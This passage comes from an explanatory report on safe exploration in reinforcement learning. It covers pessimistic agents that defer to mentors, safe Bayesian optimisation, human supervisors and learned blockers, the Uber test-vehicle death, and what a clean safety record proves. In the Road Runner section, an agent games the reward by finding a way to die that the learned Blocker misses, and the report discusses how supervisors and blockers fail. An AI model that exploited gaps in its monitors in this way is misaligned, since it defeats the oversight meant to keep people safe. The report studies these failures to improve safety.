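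CRABS began with a policy that was safe but earned almost no reward. It had no violations on simulated tasks with two to four state variables, including one in which a rod had to swing as far as possible without reaching 90 degrees. Earlier methods had hundreds of violations before they did reasonably well on them. Luo and Ma do not offer a complete formal guarantee, because the search may miss a state that breaks the condition, and a neural network's uncertainty estimate may be too low.

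### Planning for the worst plausible world

All these methods require the designer to say what counts as harm. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, ask how an agent could avoid failures its designers never thought of. Their agent starts with a very large collection of possible worlds, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the agent's actions. It gives each world a probability, which it updates as it learns.

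At every step, the agent considers the worlds it believes most probable, adding them in order until their total probability exceeds a fixed threshold, β. It then scores each plan by its worst result in any of those worlds and chooses the plan with the highest score. Suppose three worlds have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. If β is 0.8, the agent considers the first two. A novel plan that would earn 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second scores 0.1, so the agent prefers a familiar plan that earns 0.5 in both. If β is 0.95, the agent also considers the third world and becomes more cautious.

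An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter let it defer to a mentor, who then chooses its action. The agent picks a world and a model of the mentor's policy at random, weighted by its beliefs, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get there. It defers if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls towards zero.

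Their safety theorem covers any event that a program of limited complexity can recognise. With probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/(cw), the agent is never the first to cause the event, although the mentor may be. Here w is the probability the agent initially gave the true world, and c relates w to the initial probability of a twin world, which behaves like the true one until the event happens and gives no reward from then on.

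The proof depends on this twin. Until the event happens, no observation can distinguish the twin from the true world, so the agent cannot rule it out. If β is large enough, the twin is among the worlds the agent considers, and any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or asks the mentor. The designers don't have to describe the event, because a large enough collection of worlds already contains its twin.

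The theorem requires a great deal of pessimism. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a β of 0.95 gives no assurance, since its bound on the probability of failure is far above 1. Lowering the bound to 1 percent would require a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone for a while first, so that the agent begins with more belief in the true world. If this raises w to 0.9, a β of about 0.99999 is enough for the 1 percent bound.

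The theorem also applies to good and bad events alike. Turning the dial to 5 for the first time is an unprecedented event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave it to the mentor. The agent can still improve on the mentor by choosing differently among familiar actions. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which earns twice as much as the other, and the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time.

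Running this agent on a realistic collection of worlds is computationally intractable. The true world must also be in the collection, and there is no limit on how long the agent may take to match the mentor. Cohen and Hutter explain that bounds on regret are impossible in such general settings because of traps, as in the Heaven or Hell problem. Their result is most useful as evidence that pessimism can protect against harms nobody has listed, though the agent must rely on a mentor for almost everything new.

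### When the constants are guesses

Before the first trial, someone has to supply the heater controller with a slope, SafeOpt with a kernel and a band width, and Cohen and Hutter's agent with a prior. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) examined what happens to SafeOpt when its kernel and band width are guesses.

The theory gives a formula for the width of SafeOpt's band, but the result is often too wide to use. For example, Sui and colleagues' formula gives about 260 standard deviations on either side of the estimate in the first round when the allowed failure probability is 1 percent, the kernel's variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.01. A band that wide would hardly ever let the learner move. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every implementation before theirs used a convenient number instead, such as 2, 3 or 4, and so lost the guarantee.

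Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 artificial functions and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each. With a band of 2 standard deviations, 2,862 runs on the worst function broke the safety limit. A newer formula gives a narrower band that is still valid, but it requires an upper bound on the function's norm, which is higher for functions that vary more sharply. No runs broke the limit when the bound was set to the true norm, 10. With a guess of 2.5, the algorithm broke the limit in 1,338 runs on the worst function, despite a nominal failure rate of 1 percent.

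| Version of the algorithm | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average over all functions | Unsafe runs, worst function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band of 2 standard deviations | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% |
| Norm guessed too low, at 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% |
| Correct norm of 10 | 30.40% | 0% | 0% |
| Norm guessed too high, at 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% |
| LoSBO, which uses a slope bound | 0.02% | 0% | 0% |

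Guessing high avoids violations, but more than two thirds of the runs with a high guess never got started. The low guess's average of 0.86 percent is misleading because it seems to meet the 1 percent target. The guarantee is supposed to hold for every function, and a designer has only one machine, which may behave like the worst of them.

The norm is also very hard to guess. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing it and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper bound. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) had already raised the same problem and concluded that SafeOpt with a fixed guess has no formal guarantee. The proofs for ActSafe and SOOPER also assume a bound on this norm, so the problem affects them too.

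Fiedler and colleagues' alternative, LoSBO, certifies new decisions using only bounds on the slope and the measurement error, as the heater controller did with its faulty thermometer. LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to choose where to look within the safe set, so a bad model can waste trials but cannot make them unsafe. Fiedler and colleagues also suggest doubling the allowance for measurement error to prevent false alarms. Otherwise, a heater at a safe 79 degrees might read 81 and set off an emergency stop.

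This method still requires a bound on the slope. In their experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated the slope from the functions they had generated and added 10 percent, which nobody can do with an unknown machine. Baumann and colleagues, who also prefer a slope bound because it is more intuitive, say that it can generally be approximated from data. Fiedler and colleagues reply that measuring the slope requires trials, and those trials have to be safe already. They are right about the first trials, for which the bound has to come from physics or from tests of similar machines. An engineer can at least work out how much extra power one unit of the dial supplies and how hot that could make the element, but there is no comparable calculation for the norm.

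Other researchers have kept the norm but tried to estimate it. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates it from data while the algorithm runs. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argued that nobody could yet ensure the practical safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms that rely on a norm bound. Soon afterwards, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) introduced a method that deliberately overestimates the norm and proved that the resulting algorithm is safe.

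That proof means the designer no longer has to supply the number, but the method still needs an assumption that connects the settings already tried with those not yet tried. As with the two kinds of heating element, a method that estimates smoothness from early readings is safe only if something else rules out a sudden change just beyond them.

### Learning the limit without crossing it

Many practical methods learn what is dangerous by comparing safe runs with unsafe ones. Luo and Ma point out that such methods can never achieve zero violations, because they need examples of failure. Even on a simple pendulum task, the methods they tested needed at least 80 unsafe runs. A model can predict a danger that the learner has not encountered, but only to the extent that the model's assumptions are correct.

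A learner may not need to know every unsafe action. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, consider a controller that has a preferred action in each situation and takes the nearest permitted one. Suppose a heater's dial goes up to 12, only settings up to 7 are safe, and the controller's preferred setting is 9. The nearest safe setting is 7, which is 2 units away. The safety constraint must therefore exclude the unsafe settings within 2 units of 9, which are those above 7 and up to 11. Wrongly permitting 11.5 does no harm, because 7 is closer to 9 and the controller will still choose it. Massiani and colleagues use the term "critical set" for the actions that the constraint must exclude.

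They conclude that a learner can follow its preferred actions, since these lead it to the dangers that matter. In a simulation of a simple hovering craft, their learner needed only 196 samples to find a policy that was safe from nearly every state where safety was possible. The policy differed from the best safe one by an average of 2 percent of the range of actions, even though the learner had identified only 57 percent of the safe combinations of state and action.

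But the learner failed four times in 20 episodes, the last time in episode 15. Massiani and colleagues show how little a learner needs to know about danger, but their method still learns part of that by failing. This is worthwhile if a failure means losing a few minutes and replacing a propeller. If the first failure would be a catastrophe, the learner has to stay inside a cautious safe set, and the designer has to accept that it will learn less.

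A system can cautiously expand its set of safe actions only if something measurable changes before a failure. The heater controller could approach 80 degrees because the thermometer showed how close it was to the limit. If the only possible sensor readings were "working" and "burnt out", settings 2, 6 and 8 would all give the same reading, and the controller would have no reason to stop before it destroyed the element. Even a sensor that shows how close the limit is helps only if it responds faster than the harm develops.

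## Letting a person supervise the first exploration

A person can often recognise a danger that no sensor measures. Someone watching a delivery robot can see that it is about to run over a cable, even if nobody has programmed it to detect cables. Supervision lets the designer use the person's knowledge during the first real runs without writing it down as a rule.

A supervisor can approve or block each action before it happens, watch the agent and take over when worried, or wait for the agent to ask for help. Approving each action suits decisions that can wait, such as whether to change a drug dose or let a software agent delete a file, but it takes a lot of labour because somebody has to review everything the agent proposes.

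Having a person take over when needed suits systems that move continuously. Nobody could approve 60 steering decisions a second, but a driver with a brake pedal may see trouble several seconds ahead. But the driver has to watch all the time, usually with nothing to do.

Asking for help suits long periods of operation in which most situations become routine. The person can do other work between questions, but the agent must recognise unfamiliar situations itself, because the person might not be watching if it misses one.

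### Blocking catastrophic actions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested blocking on agents learning to play Atari games. They defined a catastrophic action as one that the supervisor considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Their procedure had five steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the person decides whether it would be catastrophic.
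2. If it would, the person substitutes a safe action and the agent receives a penalty.
3. The program records each situation, the proposed action and the person's decision.
4. After a few hours, the program trains an image classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate those decisions.
5. The Blocker replaces the person and checks every action from then on.

The researchers made the Blocker cautious by having it block any action whose estimated danger exceeded a low threshold. They could then raise the threshold until the agent was free enough to learn the game.

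Losing an Atari game harms nobody, so "Trial without Error" designated certain game events as catastrophes. A person supervised the slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours (4 hours for Pong). The Blocker, a model trained to imitate that person's interventions, then supervised at full speed for 12 to 24 hours.

| Game | Event that counted as a catastrophe | Result with supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
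| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

Agents without supervision caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Supervision did not noticeably slow the learning. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one previously rewarded for causing catastrophes.

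The supervisor could prevent each of these catastrophes at the last moment, for example by moving the paddle up, so they needed no skill at the game. But the mistake that loses a point in Pong may come hundreds of frames before the loss, when nothing looks wrong. To block that mistake, a supervisor would have to understand the game well enough to see where it would lead.

The first Blocker for Road Runner failed. Dying at a particular moment makes the game repeat part of Level 1, where the agent can earn more points than on Level 2, so dying then can raise its score. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. The Blocker didn't stop this, probably because it looked too different from the training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of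 an unsupervised agent.

Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker. This reduced the average death rate from one in every 500 frames to one in every 10,000. A classifier that is right about nearly all actions may still not be enough, because a learner will keep exploiting any mistake that earns it reward.

Penalizing agents heavily for catastrophes without blocking their actions did not work either. The agents caused far fewer catastrophes but never stopped completely. In Pong, this was because they forgot what they had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3 as it continued to learn. A long period without dangerous proposals is therefore a poor reason to remove the supervisor while the agent is still learning.

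### The labour that blocking requires

Saunders and colleagues estimated how long a person must watch by multiplying together the time per observation, the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

The number of observations per catastrophic one was low only because a new agent often attempts catastrophes. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, the number rose to about 100,000. Starting with such an agent would have required 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days of nonstop watching, to teach the Blocker one very simple rule. A safer agent can therefore take much longer to supervise. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the researchers estimated at least a year of supervision, because agents of the time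 might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the relevant rooms.

They suggested several ways to save labour, such as having the agent look for catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them, or calling the person only when the agent approaches somewhere new. The second would require a program that always calls the person when a new kind of catastrophe is possible.

Agents now learn from much less data than in 2017, and later methods also make better use of each intervention. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) uses the term "learning from interventions" for training in which a person watches the agent and overrides it when necessary. It also describes a method in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a policy trained on human demonstrations.

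*UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on training real robots, describes several more recent methods. In HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger, the supervisor decides when to take over, while ThriftyDAgger bases that decision on how new and how risky the situation is. RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so the agent can learn from a supervisor who notices trouble but does not correct it well. HIL-SERL stores the supervisor's corrections both as demonstrations and as ordinary experience.

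According to *UniIntervene++*, these systems still generally leave the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and work out how to correct it. In the paper's own system, a second learned agent decides when to intervene and what correction to make, and a person can still take over if it fails. This may save the operator a lot of work, but the second agent learns alongside the first and also starts with little experience, so the option of human takeover matters most at the beginning.

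### Labelling actions between runs

A supervisor doesn't have to watch in real time if the agent stays within what it already knows to be safe. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) introduced SABRE, an algorithm that queries a person between runs about whether particular actions would have been safe. The paper's example is a cleaning robot that must avoid stairs and electrical cords. Its owner can easily say whether driving forward at the top of the stairs is safe, but would struggle to give the danger a number.

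SABRE starts with a policy known to be safe, such as not moving, and a set of candidate rules, each of which classifies every action in every situation as safe or unsafe. It then works as follows:

1. The program finds the policies that are safe under every remaining candidate.
2. Using only these policies, it trains the robot to reach situations where the candidates disagree about some action.
3. After a batch of runs, the person labels the disputed actions in the situations the robot encountered.
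4. The program discards every candidate that contradicts a label, which may allow more policies to count as safe.
5. After enough rounds, it trains the robot on the real task, again using only policies that it knows to be safe.

With a person supervising, the robot can learn that an action is dangerous without taking it. A heater whose only readings are "working" and "burnt out" gives no warning before it fails, but an electrician could tell the controller that setting 9 is too high.

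A yes-or-no label contains less information than a measurement because it does not show how close an action is to the limit. If the electrician says that setting 4 is safe and setting 9 is not, the settings between them remain in doubt. Each question about the middle of the remaining range halves it, so nine answers would locate the limit to within a hundredth of a setting. SABRE uses ideas from active learning, the study of how to learn from few, well-chosen labels. The number of labels it needs grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. Reducing the permitted shortfall in reward from 10 percent to 1 percent roughly doubles the bound on labels but multiplies the bound on practice runs by at least ten.

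Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small simulated task with five steps per run and four possible actions. They repeated the experiment five times, with 7,000 runs each time. SABRE took no unsafe actions and ended with nearly the best possible reward, while a standard algorithm took many unsafe actions before reaching a similar reward. The labels covered only about 0.2 percent of the combinations of situation and action that came up. SABRE's rewards were negative for most of the training because it first followed a low-reward route on which it could learn the safety rule faster.

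The guarantee of no unsafe actions is absolute, but only if the true safety rule is among the candidates and every label is correct. If the owner labels a dangerous action as safe even once, the program will discard the true rule because it contradicts the label, and the robot may then take dangerous actions in other situations too. A designer could guard against this by asking two people, or by discarding a candidate only after several labels contradict it, but Bennett and colleagues' proof does not cover such changes.

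### Why an agent cannot simply ask less and less

An agent that asks for help should need less of it as it learns. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues examined when this is possible without a catastrophe. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts alone or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff for each round is again the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the payoffs are multiplied together. The agent never sees these payoffs, because in real life we can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was.

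Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period minus the agent's. If the mentor has a 99 percent chance of getting through 10,000 rounds safely and the agent has a 96 percent chance, the regret is 0.03. The goal is for regret to approach zero as the planned number of rounds grows, while the agent asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of them.

Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent's rate of asking its mentor for help falls towards zero, in some cases it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. They represent each situation as a number between 0 and 1 and divide that range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the others.

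For example, if the agent can ask 1,000 questions over a million rounds and there are 10,000 sections, at least 90 percent of the sections never receive an answer. The agent has to guess in those sections and is wrong about half the time, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. In one version of the construction, each wrong action has an average chance of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe across all 450,000 is about 1 in 75,000.

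### When asking for help works

The mentor in this construction follows a policy with no pattern that the agent could learn. Plaut and colleagues obtain a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy matching every possible pattern of two actions. The rule "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" has a VC dimension of 1. It can produce either action at one distance, but no version of it brakes for a far obstacle and not for a near one. (If the class is simple only in this sense, the situations must also not be too concentrated in a few places. A stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, removes that condition.)

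They also assume that advice carries over to similar situations, which they call local generalisation. If the agent uses the mentor's action from another situation, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a constant, L, times the distance between the two situations. With L = 0.01 and a distance of 0.2, the borrowed advice adds at most 0.002 to the chance of catastrophe.

The algorithm repeats these steps:

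1. It keeps a list of policies that the mentor might be following and gives each a weight.
2. In a small, randomly chosen share of rounds, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of the policies that predicted the wrong action.
3. It chooses a policy, usually at random in proportion to the weights, and looks up that policy's action for the current situation.
4. It finds the nearest recorded situation in which the mentor took the same action.
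5. If that situation is too far away, the agent asks the mentor, takes the action shown and records it. Otherwise, it takes its own proposed action.

The weights limit how often the agent makes a mistake, and the distance check limits how dangerous each mistake can be. If the agent differs from the mentor 40 times and each difference adds at most 0.0005 to the risk, the total added risk is at most 0.02. Under these assumptions, the total regret and the rate of asking approach zero as the planned number of rounds grows.

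The agent achieves this by setting a stricter distance threshold when it has longer to run. To choose how near a recorded situation has to be, it must know the number of rounds in advance or plan for successively longer periods. A threshold chosen for a week-long deployment could therefore be too loose for a year-long one.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may accomplish nothing. In their 2025 extension, Plaut and colleagues consider an agent that must also earn reward, cannot start again after a mistake and may never see exactly the same situation twice. They compare its reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, if the agent enters Hell when the mentor would have entered Heaven, its total reward falls further behind the mentor's at every later step.

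The same algorithm works in this setting. The proof splits the lost reward into two parts. One comes from the agent getting into worse situations than the mentor would have, and the other from acting worse than the mentor in the situations it reaches. The agent never sees the payoffs, so its safety guarantee holds for every kind of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation. The proof uses this to show that the agent must reach nearly the same range of situations as the mentor.

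If each step earns at most 1 unit of reward, the agent earns less than the mentor by at most (T + 1) times the total added risk of catastrophe, where T is the number of steps. With an added risk of 0.001 over 10,000 steps, the difference is at most about 10 units. Plaut and colleagues know of no earlier proof that an agent can earn high reward while becoming self-sufficient in an unknown, unlimited environment without resets.

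The bounds become much worse as the number of features describing each situation, n, increases. Apart from constants and slowly growing terms, the bound on the share of rounds in which the agent asks is T to the power of −1/(2n + 2). Setting those constants to 1 gives a rough idea of the effect:

| Features describing a situation | Share of 1 million rounds in which the agent may ask | Increase in rounds needed to make that share ten times smaller |
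|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 percent | 10 thousand times |
| 2 | 10 percent | 1 million times |
| 5 | 32 percent | 1 trillion times |
| 10 | 53 percent | 10²² times |

The number of questions grows quickly with the number of features because the mentor's answers have to cover the space of situations. If every situation must lie near an answer, and answers are spaced a tenth of each feature's range apart, one feature requires about 10 answers, two require about 100 and ten require about 10 billion. These counts are a worst case, since real situations often occupy only a small part of the space. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with existing records could greatly reduce the number of questions.

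### What "similar" has to mean

The guarantee depends on measuring the distance between cases in a way that reflects danger. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on X-rays, one 3 millimetres wide and the other 3.1. The spots probably carry about the same risk of cancer, so advice about one should apply to the other. But if the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, the measure must place the two spots far apart, even though they look almost the same.

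A closed glass door may look much like an open doorway to a robot that compares camera images. If the mentor drove straight through the doorway, the robot may try to drive through the glass door too. Asking more questions about doorways would not help, because the glass door would not prompt the robot to ask.

The agent doesn't need to know L or which features make situations similar, but it must be able to measure exactly how far a new situation is from the nearest recorded one. Plaut and colleagues compare this to detecting unfamiliar inputs perfectly, which they call a major open problem. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly for this reason and partly because it needs too much computation.

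### Doing better than the mentor

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) had proved a different result for an agent that starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how its advisor behaves. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must have at least a small chance, ε, of taking the best action in each state.

The advisor takes only safe actions, so any action it might take is safe. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and works out the best policy for it. It takes that policy's next action if the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. Otherwise, it delegates the choice to the advisor. After every observation, the agent updates its beliefs and drops hypotheses that have become too improbable.

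Delegating helps the agent learn which actions are safe. When the advisor takes an action, the agent can rule out any hypothesis that implies the advisor would never take it. With ε at 5 percent, the agent may need to delegate about 20 times in the same state, on average, to see the best action there.

Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible performance, while Plaut and colleagues compare their agent's performance only with the mentor's. If a nurse alternates between two safe treatments, Kosoy's agent can learn which works better and use it every time. The number of delegations also grows slowly. When the agent plans 16 times further ahead, the main term in the bound only doubles.

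Kosoy's setting is much more restrictive. It assumes a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses, and that one of the hypotheses is true. The bound grows with the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5, so a hundred times as many hypotheses make it at least a thousand times larger. Kosoy's agent needs no measure of similarity because, as Plaut and colleagues point out, an agent with finitely many states can eventually ask about all of them. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also defers to a mentor and can handle far more possible worlds, but it has no bound on how long learning takes.

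An advisor who is nearly always safe does not meet Kosoy's condition. If a tired nurse once gives a dangerous dose, the agent may conclude that the dose is safe and later give it without asking. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee allows for an imperfect mentor, but they suggest that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application if no mentor for it is almost entirely safe.

### How many dangers get past a careful supervisor

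Real supervisors miss some dangerous actions. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, and a person catches 95 percent of the dangerous ones. On average, 10 actions are dangerous, and the expected number of misses is 0.5. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.00005)^10,000, or about 39 percent. A 95 percent catch rate is therefore far too low if a single miss would be catastrophic.

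To reduce the chance of missing at least one dangerous action to 1 percent, the person would have to catch 99.9 percent of them. Adding a second person who independently caught 95 percent of what the first missed would reduce that chance to about 2.5 percent. But two people with the same training, watching the same screen during a boring night shift, will often miss the same things.

False alarms make the job harder. If the supervisor also blocks 2 percent of the safe actions, the 10,000 actions will include about 200 false alarms and fewer than 10 correct blocks. Roughly 95 percent of the interruptions will then be unnecessary, which gives both the supervisor and the company a reason to intervene less.

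The 95 percent catch rate is also hard to verify, because 10,000 actions contain only about 10 dangerous ones. A company can test its supervisors by inserting simulated dangers. A supervisor who catches 59 in a row has shown, with 95 percent confidence, a catch rate of at least 95 percent. Showing 99.9 percent would require about 3,000 in a row, and the result would apply only to dangers like those in the test.

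### The Uber test-vehicle death

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

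| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects the pedestrian but does not recognise her as one |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determines that a collision is imminent and relies on the operator to act |
| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator begins to steer |

The system classified the woman as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist at different times. Each time the classification changed, the system ignored her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. When it recognised the emergency, it delayed braking by one second to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the operator take over. Its design also prevented emergency braking if braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it.

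The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and weak measures against inattention as contributing causes.

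Training and experience had not prevented the operator's inattention. She had completed three weeks of training, supervised the same route in automated mode 73 times and received an award for her performance. Uber banned operators from using phones and had a camera facing them, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. In the 11 months up to February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule.

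Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each vehicle about five months before the crash. It had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving because the two systems might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, the built-in brakes avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

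When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber no longer relied on operators to stay attentive just because the rules required it. It used two operators again and left the built-in braking on. It also installed cameras that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds, and later limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift.

### Why a safer agent is harder to watch

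The NTSB reviewed research on automation complacency and concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully as it comes to seem reliable. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial control, air traffic control and aviation crashes, and the NTSB had found it in the grounding of a passenger ship. The NTSB also cites 1982 work by Davies and Parasuraman, which reported that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

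This can cancel out the benefit of a better agent. Suppose training reduces the rate of dangerous actions in the earlier example from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, but the supervisor becomes less attentive and catches only half of them. The supervisor then misses an average of 0.5 dangerous actions in every 10,000 actions, the same as before.

Having the agent ask for help may reduce this problem, because the person then knows when to pay attention. But a person who has been doing something else needs time to understand the situation, and an agent that asks too often encourages people to answer without looking. The agent also cannot ask about a danger that it does not recognise as unfamiliar.

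### What the supervisor has to be able to do

A supervisor can protect the agent only from dangers they recognise. They are most likely to miss a danger when the task is new to everyone, or when an action looks harmless until much later. A warehouse worker can see that a robot is about to hit a shelf, but may not notice that its route is slowly wearing out the only lift. Before relying on a supervisor, the designer should show them examples of immediate and delayed dangers and measure how many they recognise.

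The supervisor also needs time to act. Saunders and colleagues could slow a video game down to suit the person, but someone supervising a real car has to react before it reaches a pedestrian. The designer should add up the time needed to notice the danger, understand it, decide what to do and operate the controls, then compare the total with the shortest warning the agent could give. If the warning is too short, the person can still help choose the route or the speed beforehand, but an automatic fallback has to handle the emergency.

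How well a supervisor stays attentive depends on working conditions as well as the person. Short shifts, a second observer and regular tests with staged dangers are likely to help more than reminders to concentrate. A supervisor who also has to record data or answer messages is not watching the system while doing so, even if the company counts the whole shift as supervised.

Finally, the person has to be available when the agent needs them. Someone who takes 30 seconds to answer a question can answer 960 in an eight-hour shift. If that person supports 100 robots that each make one decision a second, the robots can ask about only one decision in 3,000. The robots also need a safe way to wait for the answer. Stopping is safe for a robot in an empty corridor but dangerous for a car on a motorway.

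### Signs that supervision is failing

Some signs appear before anyone is hurt:

- The supervisor approves nearly everything, or answers faster than anyone could read the request.
- Takeovers come later and later, or only after the agent has started to do something dangerous.
- Recordings show near misses in which nobody intervened.
- The agent enters new surroundings but does not ask more questions.
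- An automatic blocker stops fewer actions while the agent's reward suddenly rises, which may mean that the agent has found a gap.
- The company removes a second supervisor or another protection because nothing has gone wrong yet.

When a supervisor intervenes less often, the agent may have become safer or the supervisor may have stopped paying attention. Inserting simulated dangers at unpredictable times can help distinguish the two. If the supervisor still catches nearly all of these, the agent has probably become safer. If not, the agent should return to slower operation or its fallback policy until someone is watching properly.

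## Widening deployment in stages

One person can supervise only a few machines, so a developer who wants wide use eventually has to let the system run in more places with less supervision. Developers usually start small and expand as long as nothing goes wrong. A record without failures is weaker evidence of safety than most people expect, which limits how fast they can safely expand.

### What a clean record proves

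Suppose a robot has the same unknown chance p of failing on every trip, independently of its other trips. The chance of n trips in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. A high p would make a long run without failures very unlikely, so we can rule out, at 95 percent confidence, every p for which (1 − p)^n is below 0.05. The highest remaining p satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the upper limit is about 3/n. For a driver with a thousand accident-free trips, this gives the 0.3 percent limit.

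*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) reverses this calculation to find how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. If one person died during the test, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

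Measuring the death rate takes even longer than showing that it is below a limit. If the fleet's death rate were similar to that of human drivers, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate it to within 20 percent. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. More common harms take less driving to test. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the fleet matches human drivers on this measure.

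*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes the same difficulty in aviation, where the rules allow at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft flying nonstop. Western aviation regulators therefore ask manufacturers to show that they followed good engineering practice, instead of asking for statistical proof about software and other design faults.

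### How much further operation is acceptable?

A company that wants to run ten cars for another month doesn't need proof about 275 million miles. Bishop and colleagues therefore ask only how much more the system can operate, given its record so far, before the chance of a mishap exceeds an accepted level. They call this amount of operation the confidence horizon.

Conservative Bayesian inference starts from the prior confidence, P, the probability before operation begins that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. Bayesian inference is the standard way to update such a probability as evidence comes in. A full Bayesian calculation would also need a probability for every possible failure rate of a faulty system, and nobody could justify all of those numbers. The conservative version needs only P and assumes the worst case for everything else.

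Let T be the amount of past operation, all of it without a mishap, and kT the amount of planned further operation. A system without faults will certainly survive both. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have survived so far. The chance of the clean record is then P + (1 − P)x. If the faulty system has a fixed failure rate, every further period of length T multiplies its chance of survival by x, so it survives the past and the planned future together with probability x^(k+1). Dividing the chance of surviving both by the chance of surviving the past gives the chance of no mishap in the planned operation:

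(P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P)x)

If a faulty system's failure rate is uncertain, x is the average over the possible rates. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the (k+1)th powers is at least as high as the (k+1)th power of the average. Spreading the probability over several rates therefore cannot worsen the outlook, so the worst case is a single rate.

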